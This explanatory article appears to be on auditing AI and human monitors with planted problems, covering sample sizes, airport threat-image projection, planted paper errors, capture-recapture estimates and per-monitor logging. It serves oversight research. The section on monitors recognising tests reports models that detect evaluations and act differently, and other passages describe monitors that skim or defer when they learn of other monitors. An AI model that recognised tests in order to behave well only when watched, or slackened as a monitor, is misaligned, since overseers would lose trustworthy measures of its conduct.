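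Small tests can mislead badly. Four of Anthropic's five planted transcripts got through its filter, but the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 28% to over 99%.

The formula assumes different cases in each condition. Using the same cases in every condition can greatly reduce the number needed, because it removes differences in difficulty. If the announcement turned 13% of cases from catches into misses and 3% from misses into catches, about 125 cases would be enough to detect the 10-point fall in the catch rate. This works well for AI monitors, which don't remember a case from one session to the next, but less well for people, who may repeat their earlier answers.

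An audit needs to sample several wordings of the announcement. In Arslan's supply-chain experiment, GPT-4.1 mini's gain in J from individual responsibility came almost entirely from one of three wordings, so a test of only one wording would have found either a large effect or almost none. Arslan's confidence interval for the average gain, 1.9 to 5.8 points, includes uncertainty from the choice of cases but not from the choice of wordings. Treating the three wordings as a sample from all possible wordings gives an average gain of 3.8 points with a standard error of 2.7, which is compatible with no effect.

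A developer should therefore write perhaps ten versions of the announcement, rotate them across the cases and examine the results for each version separately. Some prompts should contain an irrelevant sentence of the same length, since Arslan's supposedly neutral text about documentation also changed J.

### Projected weapons at airports

Airports have run seeded tests for decades. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener flags it, then immediately reveals the projection. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, so the projections also give screeners the individual feedback that restored effort in the Berlin experiments.

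Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years to find out how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals require 0.8 or 0.9, and reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 projections per screener.

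The number needed rose over the four years, probably because screeners got better at finding the projections. Once the average detection rate approached 90%, most screeners scored near the top and the test could no longer separate them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images before that happens.

They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on projections also did better in covert tests. But they found only 79% of the real items, which was lower than the rate for projections. Scores on planted problems are therefore more useful for comparing monitors, or for following one monitor over time, than for estimating how many real problems get through.

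Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners on 600 projected images. Roughly one image in six had a visible flaw that made it look fake, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Badly aligned items were easier to find, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that without the misaligned items, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Obvious fakes therefore probably explain little of the gap between projected and real items.

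The airport's system could not measure false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. A screener who simply rejected more bags would have scored better on projections without getting any better at telling threats from harmless bags. A monitoring audit avoids this problem by including clean cases.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to AI. They planted 357 errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general consistency across 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies with up to four errors each, graded as subtle, clear or blatant. Twelve AI reviewers then read the copies.

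The best reviewer found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and the worst found 1%. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 61%, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Developers therefore can't assume that leading models check about equally well. The whole benchmark cost less than $1,000 in model fees, so expense is no reason to avoid such a test.

It also shows some of the difficulties. Three language models decided whether each review had found a planted error. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions by hand and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. Zubeldia and colleagues also report false alarms as a share of each reviewer's flags, not of harmless items, so their figures don't give J.

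Designers can misjudge how hard a planted problem is to find. In the machine learning papers, reviewers found 71% of the "subtle" general errors but only 45% of the "clear" ones, because the subtle ones included typos and repeated words. Arslan was similarly surprised when moving the supply-chain test to software. GPT-4.1 mini never noticed a small shortfall between planned and completed tests, but it flagged the same shortfall 42% of the time when Arslan put it into quantities that had to match exactly. Arslan tried out each type of defect beforehand and dropped any that either model flagged at least 90% or at most 5% of the time, because those types can't reveal much of a change in effort.

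The mix of problems matters for human reviewers too. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online participants an AI's reasoning about a moral question. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a planted contradiction, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so J was 0.54 for contradictions and 0.24 for omissions. Confident wording lowered detection. An audit that planted only contradictions would greatly overstate how well such reviewers notice what an agent left out.

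### When real problems are rare

Test sets often contain far more problems than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that attacks made up about half of one published detector's test set. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of problems and flags 10% of harmless items. If half the items have problems, 89% of its flags are correct. If one item in a thousand has a problem, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, so the monitor is far less useful even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same.

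The rates may also change with how common problems are. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* usually stopped checking when its prompt gave a low error rate. A model that reads each item in a fresh session can't know how rare problems are unless it is told. When testing people, or models that read many items in one session, the developer should spread the planted cases thinly through ordinary work.

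An AI monitor that reads 10,000 items a day, 1% of them seeded, would get through 350 seeded cases in less than four days. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 trajectories a week, so if five of those were planted, reaching 350 would take 70 weeks. Even at that rate, the planted cases might outnumber the real ones. For human stages, a developer may have to accept a test that detects only large lapses.

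Each item should also contain only one planted problem. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on code with varying numbers of security flaws. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but 62% in files with three. Qwen2.5-72B's detection rate fell from 91% with one flaw to 39% with nine. A monitor that stops after its first find would look careless on items with several problems, even though one find is often enough to raise the alarm.

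### Monitors that recognise a test

A language model may notice that a case is planted and examine it differently from ordinary traffic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in each of six models, simple classifiers using the model's internal activations could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Earlier work described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that leading models can also tell the two apart when asked to classify a transcript.

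Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes research in which adding or removing a model's written remarks about being in a test had at most a small effect on its answers. In other research, strengthening or weakening the model's internal signal of being in a test changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

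The bias can go either way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

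These studies tested models' own behaviour, not their work as monitors. In the three-condition test, a monitor that realises someone is scoring its verdicts has a reason to ignore the announcement about other monitors, much as people did when they expected individual feedback. Conditions (a) and (b) would then probably look alike even if the monitor skims in ordinary use, so a clear fall in J is stronger evidence than no fall.

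Developers can check in several ways whether a monitor recognizes planted tests. They can give another copy of the monitor a mix of planted and real items and ask which are planted. They can compare how many files the monitor opens on clean test cases and on ordinary traffic, which requires no labelled answers. They can also compare its detection rate on planted problems with its record on real ones found by other means, as the airport did with covert tests.

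### Estimating what every monitor missed

Seeded tests cover only the kinds of problem that someone thought to plant. Auditors can use the overlap between the real problems each monitor caught to estimate roughly how many they all missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

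Suppose monitor A flags 40 real problems, monitor B flags 30, and 24 are on both lists. B caught 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B catches 60% of all problems, its 30 catches imply a total of 50:

total ≈ 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists contain 46 different problems (40 + 30 − 24), so both monitors missed about four more. For small counts, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a corrected version, Chapman's estimate, (40 + 1)(30 + 1)/(24 + 1) − 1, which is 49.8 here.

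The calculation assumes that B is as likely to catch a problem A missed as one A found, which is false if their errors are correlated. The problems A catches tend to be the easier ones, so B's 60% success rate on them overstates its overall success rate, and the estimated total is too low. If the two monitors are identical and flag the same 40 problems, the formula gives a total of 40 and no misses, whatever the true number.

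The planted errors in Song's experiment show how large the mistake can be. Claude found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were on both lists. The estimated total is 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, which implies that the two models missed 17. The actual total was 150, and they missed 65, even though their misses were only moderately correlated.

Errors in counting or matching reports can bias the estimate in either direction. If A's list includes false alarms that B didn't raise, they increase A's count without increasing the overlap, and the estimate is too high. It is also too high if two monitors describe the same problem differently and nobody matches their reports. Treating two different problems as one makes the estimate too low.

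In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used a related method to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. In tests where logging software actually crashed and restarted, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. In separate simulations, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that a third source, a record of the final state, could not capture. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, and nothing else in the estimate indicated a problem.

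With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, the record of what the agents had actually changed, raised that to 269. This suggests comparing a text-reading monitor's catches with those of a check on the system's final state, not only with those of another text-reading monitor.

Reviewing a random sample of cleared items gives an upper limit on the number of missed problems. If a thorough reviewer examines 1,000 cleared items and finds no problems, the true rate is very probably below 3 in 1,000. That still allows up to 300 missed problems among 100,000 cleared items, so an audit may end up with a low estimate from the overlap and a high upper limit from the sample.

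### What to log for each monitor

A developer who records only whether the ensemble caught each problem can easily overlook a lapsed monitor. Suppose three independent monitors each detect 80% of problems and one flag is enough. Together they detect 99.2%. If one of them drops to 30%, the total falls only to 97.2%. Detecting that change reliably would take about 700 seeded cases in each period, compared with about a dozen if the developer used the lapsed monitor's own record. Arslan, who also scored the agents as a group, admits that group scoring can hide changes in individual agents and says that "it did".

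The log should therefore contain each monitor's detections, false alarms, unique catches and the evidence it opened. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) suggests summarizing each monitor's performance by how often it fires on clean runs and on runs with errors. If a monitor fires equally often on both, its alarms don't help the developer distinguish them.

Unique catches are problems that only one monitor found. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions about which studies to include in a review. Seven of the 316 eligible studies appeared in only one set, always one from a human workflow, and totals alone would not have shown this contribution.

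But a monitor's unique catches also depend on the other monitors. In the example with three monitors, each one starts out as the only monitor to catch 3.2% of problems. When one monitor's catch rate falls to 30%, that figure rises to 11.2% for each of the other two, though neither has improved. A sudden rise in one monitor's unique catches can therefore mean that another has stopped checking.

The files a monitor opened show only what evidence it could have used. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Their records label evidence by whether an agent used it, acknowledged it without acting on it, received it but never mentioned it, or never saw it. The same labels would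 help in auditing a monitor. Evidence it never opened suggests skimming, while evidence it acknowledged but didn't flag suggests deference or a high threshold for flagging.

A planted signal can test whether a monitor uses its evidence at all. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) added the made-up word "zorblax" to the evidence and to one of several candidate descriptions. The monitors almost always picked the matching description, so they were reading the evidence. In an audit, a developer could plant a problem that shows up in only one file, so a monitor would have to use that file to detect it.

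### Matching the repair to the failure

| Result of the audit | Likely failure | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| J falls when the monitor learns of others | Effort loss | Remove the announcement, or require specific checks |
| J falls when it sees a wrong verdict | Deference | Hide the verdict until it files its own |
| Monitors working alone miss the same cases | Correlated errors | Give one of them different evidence |
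| Detection and false alarms fall together, with no loss at equal false-alarm rates | Higher threshold | Reset the threshold |
| J is low in every condition | Weak monitor | Improve its instructions or tools, or replace it |

The easiest remedy for an AI monitor's reduced effort is often to delete every mention of other monitors from its prompt and files. If the monitor needs that information, the developer can make the important checks compulsory. In the peer-review benchmark, Claude Code could fetch cited papers but never did. A system that always fetched them found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code with similar instructions. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature. If a monitor still skims, the developer can then retrain it with a reward for its own verdicts. Individual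 scores are a better remedy for human monitors, because their colleagues are harder to conceal.

When monitors miss the same errors, changing what they can see may help more than changing the model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three AI judges to find unsupported claims, with and without the source text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best judge without the source scored 0.59 and the worst judge with it scored 0.78, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In another test, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the detections, so the extra evidence need not be long. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

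Sometimes the best repair is to remove a monitor, such as one that adds false alarms but catches nothing the others miss. The developer can delete its flags from the audit results, recalculate the ensemble's detection and false-alarm rates, and then rerun the remaining monitors with prompts that no longer mention it. Removing monitors one at a time is important because two identical copies each have no unique catches, but dropping both could lose everything they found.

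Removing one of two monitors can also raise detection if each becomes so much less diligent because of the other that both fall below the break-even rate. Before removing an AI monitor, it's worth hiding the two from each other, because that may restore their effort and keep the benefit of the second check.
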